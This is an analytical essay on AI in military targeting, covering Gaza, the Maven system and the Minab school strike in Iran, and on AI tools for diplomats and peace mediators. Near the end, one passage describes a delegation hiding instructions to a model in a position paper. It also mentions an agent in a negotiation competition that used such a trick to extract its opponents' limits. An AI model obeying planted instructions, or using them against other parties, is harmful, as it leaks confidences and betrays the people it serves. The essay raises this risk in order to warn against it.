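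Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, according to Probasco. A cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision. If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander each had to review it, they would have about 14 seconds apiece. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) gives the aim as 1,000 strikes an hour, which is a much more alarming goal. Dismissing an obviously wrong detection can take a second, and a cell that did this 900 times would have more than ten minutes of staff time for each of the remaining 100 decisions.

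### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's forces have reportedly used several AI systems in Gaza, including Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which proposes people. Arab News describes such systems as searching surveillance footage, intercepted communications and older records for targets, then suggesting which weapons to use and when. With their help, analysts' output reportedly rose from roughly 50 targets a year to a peak of 100 a day.

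The Israeli outlet +972 reported in 2024 that people gave only cursory checks to the lists produced by Lavender, an Israeli army system. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because an officer can do the required examination in 20 seconds.

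Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to check each target was probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, which they treat as part of Israel's rules of engagement. The published numbers give this some support. Checking 100 targets for 20 seconds each takes 33 minutes, but one officer on an eight-hour shift could have spent almost five minutes on each. The number of targets therefore did not require 20-second checks, unless Lavender's lists were much longer than the published 100 a day.

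The confidence level required to list someone as a suspected fighter can matter much more than the time spent checking the list. Suppose a program scores people by how likely they are to be fighters. With a strict cut-off, it lists 1,000 people, of whom 50 are civilians. With a looser one, it lists 3,000, of whom 450 are civilians. If a thorough review catches half of the mistakes, the looser list still contains 225 civilians, more than four times as many as the strict list contains with no review. These numbers are invented, but any program that ranks people by likelihood will list more civilians by mistake as the cut-off falls.

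This arrangement also divides responsibility awkwardly, because the commander who sets the cut-off never sees the names, which go to a different officer. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that people remain responsible for mistakes when they use AI but feel that responsibility less, which could make them more willing to use force.

Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems have had the most attention, but other armies use AI on a similar scale. A former Ukrainian deputy defence minister told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, identifying targets and placing them on a map. Using AI to sort this footage is less disputed than what happens between mapping a target and striking it.

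### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. Software cannot fully explain the increase, since the number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft, ships and missiles are within range.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The software therefore contributed both to sorting images and to the fourth step above, in which staff decide what matters most.

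On March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, announced that American forces had struck more than 5,500 targets. He said that AI tools sifted data in seconds and shortened work that used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no systems. In April he repeated that "humans are always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. No published evidence contradicts these statements, but they don't explain how the target list reached the person who gave the last approval or how long that person spent on each target.

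Public information about language models in the war comes from journalists, researchers and suppliers. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and CSIS says that its model Claude has supplied Maven's language abilities. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Caution about that claim is sensible because CSIS credits Maven as a whole with helping to strike that many, and Maven also contains computer-vision programs, databases and ranking algorithms. Claude could have summarised documents about a target without having suggested it.

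Even legislators seem unsure. *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA24, quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, as saying that there was "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting in Iran, and that she needed to know for a fact. Cooper had already said publicly that AI was helping commanders make decisions in the campaign, so if the agency quoted her fairly, she may have meant AI choosing targets by itself.

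### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and some counts reach 175. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

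The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 walls and entrances separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, and the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, the main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

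In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and Centcom's staff had to finish the target lists quickly. They entered the site into Maven while it was still classified as a military facility, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to assess how proposed targets fitted an operation's aims, but much of that work now took several minutes.

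An early account, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. The Bloomberg account agrees that the information was outdated but adds that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

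Both accounts can be right. If the software did what its makers designed it to do, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. A screen without warnings looks the same whether the software has checked the data and found nothing wrong or has never checked it. Taking the absence of a warning as reassurance is the kind of automation bias that the experiments with aircraft pictures could not detect.

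Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly enabled Maven to review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The check that staff mistakenly thought they already had was therefore feasible. The new feature may make it more reasonable to trust the system to catch errors, but a more reliable check also gives people less reason to review the intelligence themselves.

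It is hard to say whether the missiles would have hit the school without Maven. The error was already in the database when the software read it, and several reviews of the building over the years had failed to correct it. Staff working by hand from the same record could have put the school on the same list. Slower work might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph, or it might only have produced a shorter list with the school still on it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reported that the testing company Vals found in November 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5, shown satellite photographs of the site, marked the school as a military target in 69 percent of trials, but this does not show how the real strike came about.

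A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Neither finding depends on whether AI was involved, because the law on choosing targets applies to the commander regardless of what software prepared the list.

### How long anyone had to check

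The published figures allow some rough arithmetic about time.

| Published figure | What it works out to |
|---|---|
| US Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, with a cell of 20 | 72 seconds of one person's time per decision |
| Gaza, up to 100 targets a day | 14 minutes per target at one desk staffed day and night |
| Iran, more than 1,000 targets on the first day | One target every 86 seconds |
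| Iran, more than 5,500 targets by March 11 | One target about every 3 minutes |

The figures for Iran measure the pace of the attacks, but people often mistake them for the time someone had to think. Many people work at the same time, and staff had chosen the first day's targets before the war started. Nobody has published the number of reviewers or the hours they worked, so the true review time could be much longer or much shorter than 86 seconds.

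A proper check of 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours at ten minutes each, or one working day for 21 people. At an hour each, it would have taken 25 people a normal working week. Either would have been a small effort next to a campaign that involved about 50,000 service members.

The Biden administration built up the Pentagon's units for this kind of work after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because of a misidentification. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, and Centcom's team fell from ten people to one. One person reviewing the whole first-day target list in a 40-hour week would have had 2.4 minutes per target, and a team of ten would have had 24. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because Centcom had not involved the team in its planning. According to the Los Angeles Times, it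 is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. A reviewer who opened a recent satellite image would have had a fair chance of spotting the problem, since the pitch and the walls were visible in commercially available images.

American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A person could therefore have approved the strike, as Cooper said people always do, without anyone having done the vetting meant to catch this mistake.

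### What outsiders can find out

Most of what the public knows about how Minab happened comes from Bloomberg's reporting. The Los Angeles Times and The Straits Times printed it, and The Decoder and IBTimes UK summarised it, so the five articles may amount to little more than one source. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were close to the inquiry and so well informed, but they were anonymous, and some may have wanted to defend their colleagues or criticise the staff cuts. Palantir and the Pentagon have their own reasons to place the fault elsewhere.

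The Pentagon has released very little about the strike on a school in Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that lawmakers were already asking in March whether AI had picked the school and whether a person had checked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hegseth's office referred reporters to Centcom, which declined to comment. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but in October advisers to Hegseth told staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that both chambers' draft defence bills would require the report's release in some form. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after finishing the report to send it to the armed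 services committee.

Publication may not settle the question about AI. After reports that strikes in Iraq in 2024 had used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been involved, according to Hehir, who campaigns against autonomous weapons. To tell whether Maven makes mistakes more or less common, investigators would need to compare the numbers of mistaken and correct strikes on targets that software suggested with those on targets that people found themselves. They cannot do this if the Pentagon's records do not show whether AI was involved. Neither one terrible error among thousands of strikes nor an admiral's assurance that the campaign is precise can answer the question. Armies made errors of this kind before they had such software, and a system that halved the error rate while increasing strikes tenfold would still produce five times as many errors.

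### From targets to the choice of war

On October 20, 2026, Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. He said this was also happening in the nuclear domain, and that faster operations and opaque systems were raising the risk of error and unintended escalation, according to *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (Global Issues, 2026), a republished UN report. The institute was about to open a forum to draft voluntary guidelines for companies, agree on definitions of terms such as autonomy, and address the use of AI by armed groups.

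Geiss was giving journalists a warning, and the UN's report does not count the decisions that people used to make and no longer do. The accounts from Gaza and Iran support a modified version of that warning. As far as anyone has shown, people still approved the strikes and made more decisions than before, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument implies. Officials deliberately cut the time spent on each approval and, at Centcom, the specialist staff supporting it, so "crowding out" describes the result better than the cause. The report gives no nuclear example, and the main public evidence on nuclear weapons is still what governments have promised.

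All of these cases except Petrov's concern what to strike after a government or commander has decided to use force. No published account shows that Maven or Claude advised President Trump on whether to attack Iran. In the Minab case, the political decision to open with an overwhelming assault set the deadline for the people who chose the targets.

Targeting software could still affect a decision to start a war by changing what a first strike can achieve. The planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is the first-strike advantage in the bargaining model. A command that can prepare 1,000 targets in days may offer a president a more tempting opening attack, and may need less notice to launch it. But aircraft and missiles limit such an attack at least as much as target lists do. The United States also opened its 2003 war in Iraq with heavy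 strikes that its much larger staffs had prepared without this software.

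## AI in the work of diplomats and mediators

On June 11, 2026, a plane carrying Qatari mediators who had been negotiating through the night was stranded at an airport in Tehran while the United States and Iran exchanged strikes. President Trump threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT", and the emir of Qatar urged him directly to wait because a deal was close. Trump called off the strikes, and days later the two governments signed an interim agreement to end the war that had begun in February. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) reconstructed these events in *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* from interviews with five officials and a diplomat.

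The turning point in their account was a conversation between two heads of state. Software may still have translated a document or drafted a clause, but people describing a crisis to reporters seldom mention such things. There is better evidence of what AI has done in other peace processes.

| Stage | In use | Tested or proposed | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Briefings, treaty searches, mass online dialogues | Simulated deals, tracking of each party's position | Deciding whom to invite and what to aim for |
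| Talks | Little that anyone has confirmed | Live transcription, strategy advice, opening rounds between AIs | Private assurances, concessions, the decision to sign |
| Monitoring | Platforms for satellite data | Automatic detection of ceasefire violations | Deciding what counts as a violation and how to respond |

### Keeping track of a conflict

*AI and the Future of Mediation* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, April 2026) reports on a workshop that CSIS and the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar, held with more than 45 mediators and technologists. The workshop found that the greatest pressure on mediators comes from dealing with many actors and with information scattered among many sources. Their teams are often small and short of time and secure analytical help.

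Both sides in Yemen's war are loose coalitions whose members change allegiance. According to *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (2021), positions became so hard to follow that it was unclear whether the dialogue was making any progress. A follow-up, *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022), suggests argument mining, in which software marks the claims in a text and the reasons given for each. At the time, researchers had not tested such methods on first-hand records of peace talks. Current language models can do this labelling without special training, so the harder problem now is probably getting permission to use the records.

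Diplomats can have too much to read even in peacetime. When 193 countries negotiated UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, they received 55,000 comments. One official spending a minute on each would need 23 working weeks to read them. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel on MOVE 37, a Harvard project on AI in negotiation. Gabriela Ramos, who worked on the UNESCO negotiation, said there that AI could have helped to map the countries' positions. A search program could also have helped another panellist, Nandita Balakrishnan, who recalled a mentor pointing out a ten-year-old piece of data that completely undermined her analysis.

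CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* proposes that AI take on limited tasks for mediators: organising documents, mapping the people and issues involved, tracking proposals from draft to draft, and generating scenarios. Mediators can catch mistakes in the first three fairly easily by checking the documents, but a bad scenario is harder to recognise because there is nothing to check it against.

### Foreign ministries and aid workers

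Diplomats first used AI for research and briefings. IBM's Cognitive Trade Advisor helped negotiators with questions about trade treaties that might otherwise have taken days or weeks to answer, according to Foreign Policy's *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy* (2023). Nathaniel Fick, then the American ambassador for cyberspace, said that ChatGPT's briefings were "qualitatively close enough" to his staff's. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the quality of their writing is unlikely to be what keeps ministries from using them more.

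In the Foreign Service Journal, Mahvash Siddiqui, an American diplomat with more than 20 years' service, describes working on a team at the State Department's Global Engagement Center that used AI in early 2021 to map disinformation aimed at Afghanistan. The team found an 800 percent surge in coordinated narratives that Iranian, Russian and Chinese actors were amplifying. It proposed a response, but institutional resistance stopped it, so the faster analysis did not help much.

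In 2025 the State and Defense departments were experimenting with their own AI systems, and Britain was working on "novel technologies" that included AI for planning negotiation scenarios, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*. This shows interest, but not that AI has changed how any ambassador negotiates, and ministries may not know whether it has. At the MOVE 37 panel, Robyn Scott, whose company Apolitical trains public officials, presented a survey of 5,000 public servants. More than 90 percent saw great potential in AI, but only 26 percent said they understood their own country's ethical rules, and many pilot projects had no systematic evaluation.

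Aid workers also negotiate, often with armed groups that control a road or a camp. AI tools for them appear to be mostly at the testing stage, as in the experiment with the invented refugee camp. Language models suit the work because so much of it is reading. But the files in a real case might name the guard who let a lorry through or the refugee who complained about him, and a leak could get either of them killed. Aid organisations also tend to have less money than foreign ministries for secure computers.

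### Mass dialogues in Yemen and Libya

The best-documented use of AI in real peace processes is consulting people who have no seat at the negotiating table. In 2020 the UN envoy's office for Yemen invited hundreds of civil society representatives to an online dialogue, where they gave their views anonymously on a ceasefire, the political talks and humanitarian needs. The UN mission in Libya held similar dialogues in 2020 and 2021. Both used Remesh, a commercial platform for live conversations with up to 1,000 people. The UN has since used it in more than 20 settings, including Afghanistan and Guatemala, according to the Finnish peacemaking organisation CMI (2026).

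A moderator asks an open question, and participants type answers and react to some of each other's. If 1,000 people each write one answer, there are a million possible reactions. If each person reacts to ten answers, the platform collects 10,000 of the million, or 1 percent. A machine-learning model estimates the rest from patterns in who agreed with whom.

The method's advantage is speed. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each round of question and answer takes minutes and the whole dialogue about an hour. A mediator who sees that young women and older men disagree about reopening a road can ask both groups why before they log off. This version also computes the model's confidence in each result, which helps keep readers from mistaking an estimate such as "60 percent agree" for a count of votes.

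A random sample of 1,000 people would measure a country's opinion to within about three percentage points, but people who join an online dialogue during a war are not a random sample. They need electricity, a connection and some confidence that nobody is watching. Young people from Central Asia and Afghanistan who took part in a UN digital dialogue raised concerns about information security, according to UNRCCA's *Youth from Central Asia and Afghanistan Engage in Digital Dialogue*. Anonymity reassures honest participants, but it also makes it easier for an armed group to have its supporters join.

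CMI tried another approach in Yemen between January and March 2025, combining a WhatsApp chatbot with software that extracts the main points from large numbers of written answers. It wanted to reach young people, who make up 69 percent of the population and are kept out of ordinary meetings by fighting and poor infrastructure, and it presents the chatbot as a complement to in-person meetings (CMI, 2025). *AI Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) examines a consultation of this kind. Kufus advises CMI, and three of the four researchers behind the 2023 study worked for Remesh, so much of the writing on these projects comes from people with a stake in them.

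Language is a practical obstacle. Remesh's staff had to add multilingual features in a hurry before a joint dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, according to the acknowledgements in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). A researcher quoted in the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* said that in Yemen, models built for the local language picked up subtleties that generic tools missed. That comparison may be outdated because general models have become much better at Arabic.

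The dialogues give a mediator a better idea of what civilians would accept, but they don't oblige the armed parties to take it into account. Even if a mediator tells a commander that most participants want the road open, the commander can keep it closed.

### Strategic Headwinds

In 2025, CSIS's Futures Lab released *Strategic Headwinds*, an interactive program for exploring the terms of a peace deal. It shares its name with a CSIS series of studies on ending the war in Ukraine. The program draws on 374 past peace agreements, expert assessments and news coverage of each side's position. A user enters priorities, and the program drafts an agreement and estimates how acceptable its provisions would be to the main parties, according to *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, UNIAN's Ukrainian summary of an article in The Economist.

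CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes some techniques the lab uses to get better answers from a general language model. One is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection, such as the terms of earlier demilitarised zones, and gives them to the model with the question. The lab also shows the model worked examples and has it reason in steps. It emphasises that the quality of the documents and the order of the questions matter as much as the model.

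The documents have two weaknesses for this purpose. A collection of peace agreements covers only talks that produced an agreement, so it cannot show which proposals made other talks collapse. News articles report public demands, which governments have reason to exaggerate, so the program may miss a possible deal. The program's estimates are still useful as a summary of public positions.

Rating provisions separately can also mislead. Suppose a draft offers Russia relief from sanctions and Ukraine a security guarantee. Each side would probably rate the other's gain as unacceptable by itself, but both might accept the two together. A user who deleted every clause that one party disliked would remove the concessions each side needs in order to agree.

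No published account shows that negotiators have used the program in talks. UNIAN reports that the US National Security Council took part in the project, and the lab has Pentagon funding, so some officials have probably seen it. CSIS's analysts have used the series. In October 2025, *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* combined the expert surveys with the model's answers, and a month later *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* did the same for the American plan.

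The lab has also made chatbots that imitate leaders, including a "Xibot" based on Xi Jinping and others in the style of Sun Tzu and Genghis Khan. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the lab, says the bots stimulate creativity, which seems a reasonable use for them. Relying on the Xibot to predict what Xi will do would be riskier, since it was trained on what he has chosen to say in public.

### Whether faster talks are better

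The Institute for Integrated Transitions, a peacebuilding organisation in Spain, sees AI as a way to save time. Its director, Mark Freeman, argues that there is often little time to negotiate before heavy bloodshed hardens positions. After studying past conflicts, he concludes that quick framework agreements and limited ceasefires, which leave the details for later, often work better than long, comprehensive talks. He told reporters for a Michigan Public story that AI "can make fast-track negotiation even faster".

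The historical pattern may partly reflect which conflicts are easy to settle. Parties that already want to stop fighting will sign sooner and keep the agreement longer, whatever the method. The time software can save also depends on how much of a negotiation is drafting and analysis. If these take up two days of a ten-day negotiation, software that did them instantly would save at most two days. Negotiators spend the rest consulting capitals, waiting for the other side to move and persuading people like Trump to hold off.

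Leaving details for later can cause serious problems. In April 2026 the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire, and Iran was expected to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Within 24 hours there were reports that the strait had closed again after Israeli strikes in Lebanon. According to NDTV's *Iran's 10-Point Truce Plan Had 3 Versions, 1 Written By 'ChatGPT'*, Vice President JD Vance said there had been a "legitimate misunderstanding", because the Iranians thought the ceasefire covered Lebanon. Software could have helped by comparing each side's account of the terms and flagging their disagreement over where the ceasefire applied. But it would have needed access to both accounts, and one side may have preferred to leave the matter vague.

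### AI in the Ukraine and Iran talks

Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund and is one of the Kremlin's main contacts with the American envoys, said at a conference in Moscow on November 27, 2026, that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". A user could ask it what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make the agreement better reflect Russia's position, according to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*.

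The Ukrainian agency UNN reported in *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) that Kirill Dmitriev was using AI to work through the details of a peace deal with Ukraine. His quoted remarks don't show that, because he was describing what someone could do with any agreement. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes that he did not say whether he had used AI in the talks with the Americans. He was also promoting Russian models at an event run by a Russian bank. Dmitriev, a senior negotiator, has confirmed that he thinks AI is useful for preparation, but nobody has shown that it produced any clause now under discussion.

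It is unclear which model Dmitriev meant. He had earlier described talking about Russia with Grok, an American chatbot, according to APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026). A negotiator who asks a foreign company's chatbot how to strengthen a draft may be revealing his government's priorities to that company. Dmitriev said that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world", according to Azernews' *Dmitriev*.

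In April, Vance said that Iran's first ten-point proposal was "probably written by ChatGPT" and went straight in the garbage, as ABP Live's *Did Iran Use ChatGPT For Its 10-Point Peace Proposal?* reports. He offered no evidence in these reports and introduced the claim with "we think". CNN reported that Iranian officials had supplied the initial proposal and that state media had presented it as Tehran's framework. Both accounts could be true, since the officials could have submitted a text that a chatbot drafted.

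Even if it is false, the accusation let Vance dismiss the proposal as unserious without answering its ten points. A carefully written draft used to suggest that a government had put some effort into a settlement, but it suggests much less now that anyone could generate one in a minute. Easier drafting may also make talks more confusing. At least three versions of the Iranian plan were circulating that week, and officials and journalists disagreed about which one counted.

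### At the table

Most of the tools for the talks themselves are still proposals. The MOVE 37 team divides a negotiation into research, analysis, strategy and execution. It has described research agents, live transcription and translation, displays that track each party's position, and simulations for testing strategies. Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, warned the panel against simply asking a language model what to do. He named three technical problems: the parties react to each other over time, they misrepresent what they want, and there is no agreed definition of success when many parties are involved.

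Choosing between draft agreements has no purely technical solution. Suppose one draft would probably get signed but break down within a year, and another would last but has little chance of being signed. A program can estimate each draft's chances of being signed and of lasting, but the mediator and the parties have to decide which risk to take.

AI translation looks closest to routine use. Foreign Policy expected it to cut the time negotiators spend waiting for interpreters. Some may miss the wait, which gives them time to think. A good interpreter also notices when a phrase will sound like an insult and can ask the speaker about it. A model could do this too, but only if its designers allowed it to interrupt a minister.

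Andrew Moore, of the Center for a New American Security, expects AI to play a larger role. He imagines AIs starting the negotiation and people working out "the final pieces". That might suit a trade agreement with hundreds of tariff lines. In a crisis, though, the final pieces are often what the war is about, and a government that had already accepted everything else would find it harder to walk away.

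### Monitoring an agreement

After an agreement, the work includes checking that the parties keep to it. The UN's GeoGuard platform combines satellite and other remote data with indicators of conflict in 26 countries, and UNRCCA notes that the platform avoids claims about causes. Researchers are testing AI for monitoring ceasefires, and Moore thinks AI could also help analyse satellite images and enforce sanctions, partly automating work that once took whole teams.

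Some commitments are much easier to monitor than others. A machine could count the ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz and show both governments within hours whether traffic had resumed. Satellites would have recorded the strikes in Lebanon in April, but no image could show whether the ceasefire covered them. A photograph of a burned-out truck doesn't show who fired first, so if a program labelled the event a violation, the accused side would question the program.

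Automatic alerts might work best as a reason for the mediator to telephone both commanders and ask about an explosion before either announces a retaliation. Publishing every alert immediately would be more transparent, but it could force leaders to respond in public to what may turn out to be an accident.

### Why many diplomats want only an assistant

At the MOVE 37 panel, all the speakers wanted people to keep authority over negotiations. Regent's Park College's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) likewise treats AI as an aid to human-led conflict resolution. Siddiqui gives the most concrete reasons. While serving in Britain before the Brexit referendum, Siddiqui met many people who were frustrated about migration from the European Union and warned Washington to prepare for the consequences. The London newspapers rarely reflected this frustration, so an AI that learned from them would have missed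 it. An AI that also used local radio and social media might have done better, so the example supports using good sources as well as having diplomats talk to local people.

Personal trust is harder for AI to replace. Stefan Heumann, a German technology policy expert, told Michigan Public that relationships between leaders can change the course of negotiations. The emir's conversation with Trump is a good example. The emir could vouch for the talks because Trump knew him and he would have hurt his reputation with Trump if he had been wrong. A model might have predicted just as accurately that the deal was close, but it would not have had a reputation with Trump at stake.

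Diplomats also need deniability. A mediator can ask each side what it would do if the other made a certain offer. Neither side has then proposed anything, so neither is embarrassed if the idea fails. Ahmed and colleagues' sources all spoke anonymously, even after the deal. A log of what officials asked a model would help an inquiry into how a war began, but if such a log leaked during peace talks, it could ruin a mediator.

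The options a model generates may not work for some disputes. In a talk summarised by the Belfer Center, a speaker named Seul said that AI can reveal blind spots and suggest ways of resolving differences, but warned that it may oversimplify conflicts over sacred values. For example, offering money for a holy site may offend people who would have discussed sharing it. A careful model can avoid this particular mistake if someone explains the dispute to it. Seul seems to worry instead about a user who treats the site as one more item to trade.

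Siddiqui also points to the accountability of public servants, which matters as much for an agreement that gives up a province as for a decision to go to war.

### The case for a larger role

Machines are more useful to mediators when there are many parties. Seven parties have 21 pairwise relationships, and 20 parties have 190. A mediator with five staff cannot follow 190 relationships as they change, but software can at least keep the record up to date. If the workshop was right about the source of the pressure, a mediator who refuses such help will know less than the parties, particularly if they use it themselves.

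Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, imagines chatbots that mediate, giving the parties a safe and neutral place to express their concerns without the emotional baggage of a human mediator. In the laboratory, people slightly preferred group statements written by an AI to those written by amateur mediators, which gives the idea some support. A commander might also admit things to a machine that he would never say to a foreign diplomat, but only if he believed that nobody else could read them.

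How large a role AI should have depends on what is blocking a deal. AI can help a lot if the parties have not noticed terms that both would accept, or if nobody has had time to draft them. It can help much less if each side expects the other to break its promises, because a better text does not make either side more trustworthy. In the Iran talks, the immediate danger was that one leader would resume bombing before the mediators had finished.

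Many wars have both problems, so a mediator could use software to find terms while handling the contacts in person. The software would still influence the talks. If the mediator asks for one draft and circulates it, that draft sets the starting point for bargaining. Asking for five drafts and rewriting the best one would give the mediator more control over that starting point.

### Leaked positions and hidden bias

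Concerns about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation dominated the workshop's discussion of whether mediators would adopt AI. A mediator's notes may contain both sides' private limits, which makes them more valuable to a spy than either government's own file. Siddiqui worries about storing diplomatic knowledge on private companies' platforms, because a company could suffer a breach, change owners or change direction. Mediators must also appear neutral, and Iran would have had good reason to object if the Qataris had stored its private limits on an American company's servers.

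CMI recommends encrypted workspaces, and an organisation can also run a model on its own computers, but neither measure prevents leaks through the model's answers. If an assistant has read both delegations' confidences and a mediator asks it for a compromise to show delegation A, the proposal may be so close to delegation B's real limit that A could work out what that limit is. Keeping the two sets of notes apart would prevent this, but it would also stop the software from looking for overlap between the two sides' positions, which is much of its value.

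The parties can attack the software as well. They write many of the documents it reads, so a delegation could hide instructions to the model in a position paper. One agent in the negotiation competition used a similar trick to get its opponents to reveal their limits. An adviser from Oxford raised this danger at the MOVE 37 panel, and Ramos answered that the systems would need continual testing against known facts.

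Bias is harder to notice than a leak. In CSIS's tests, models recommended force at very different rates and treated countries differently, and a mediator's tool could tilt a draft without any single clause showing it. Some errors are obvious, as when one system's answer to the CSIS lab about deterrence in the Arctic included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs, because the system associated deterrence with police work. A subtler failure might be a list of options that omits the arrangement one side's culture would find natural. Ramos warned that models trained mostly on one language can favour individual welfare over more communal ideas of what is good.

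Public information is another source of imbalance. Andrew Reddie pointed out that the United States publishes a great deal about itself and its adversaries publish little. A model would therefore probably predict Washington's compromises better than Moscow's or Pyongyang's, and a mediator who relied on it might ask more of the United States because its flexibility was easier to predict.

An evaluator could detect some bias toward one party by giving a model the same dispute twice, with the parties' names exchanged, and comparing the terms it drafts. If the terms changed, the mediator would know to correct for the bias or choose another model. The test works best with invented disputes, because in a real one the names carry information that ought to affect the terms.

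Atalan and colleagues recommend evaluations designed for mediation, along with training, rules for use and partnerships through which charities, international organisations and foreign ministries could adopt AI securely. They would begin with a small pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios. This is a sensible start because simulations need none of the parties' secrets and mistakes in them do little harm. Judging the pilot will be difficult, however. A model asked to simulate the talks that ended an earlier war may have been trained on accounts of how they ended, so evaluators would need unpublished records of negotiations and would have to persuade the holders to share them.
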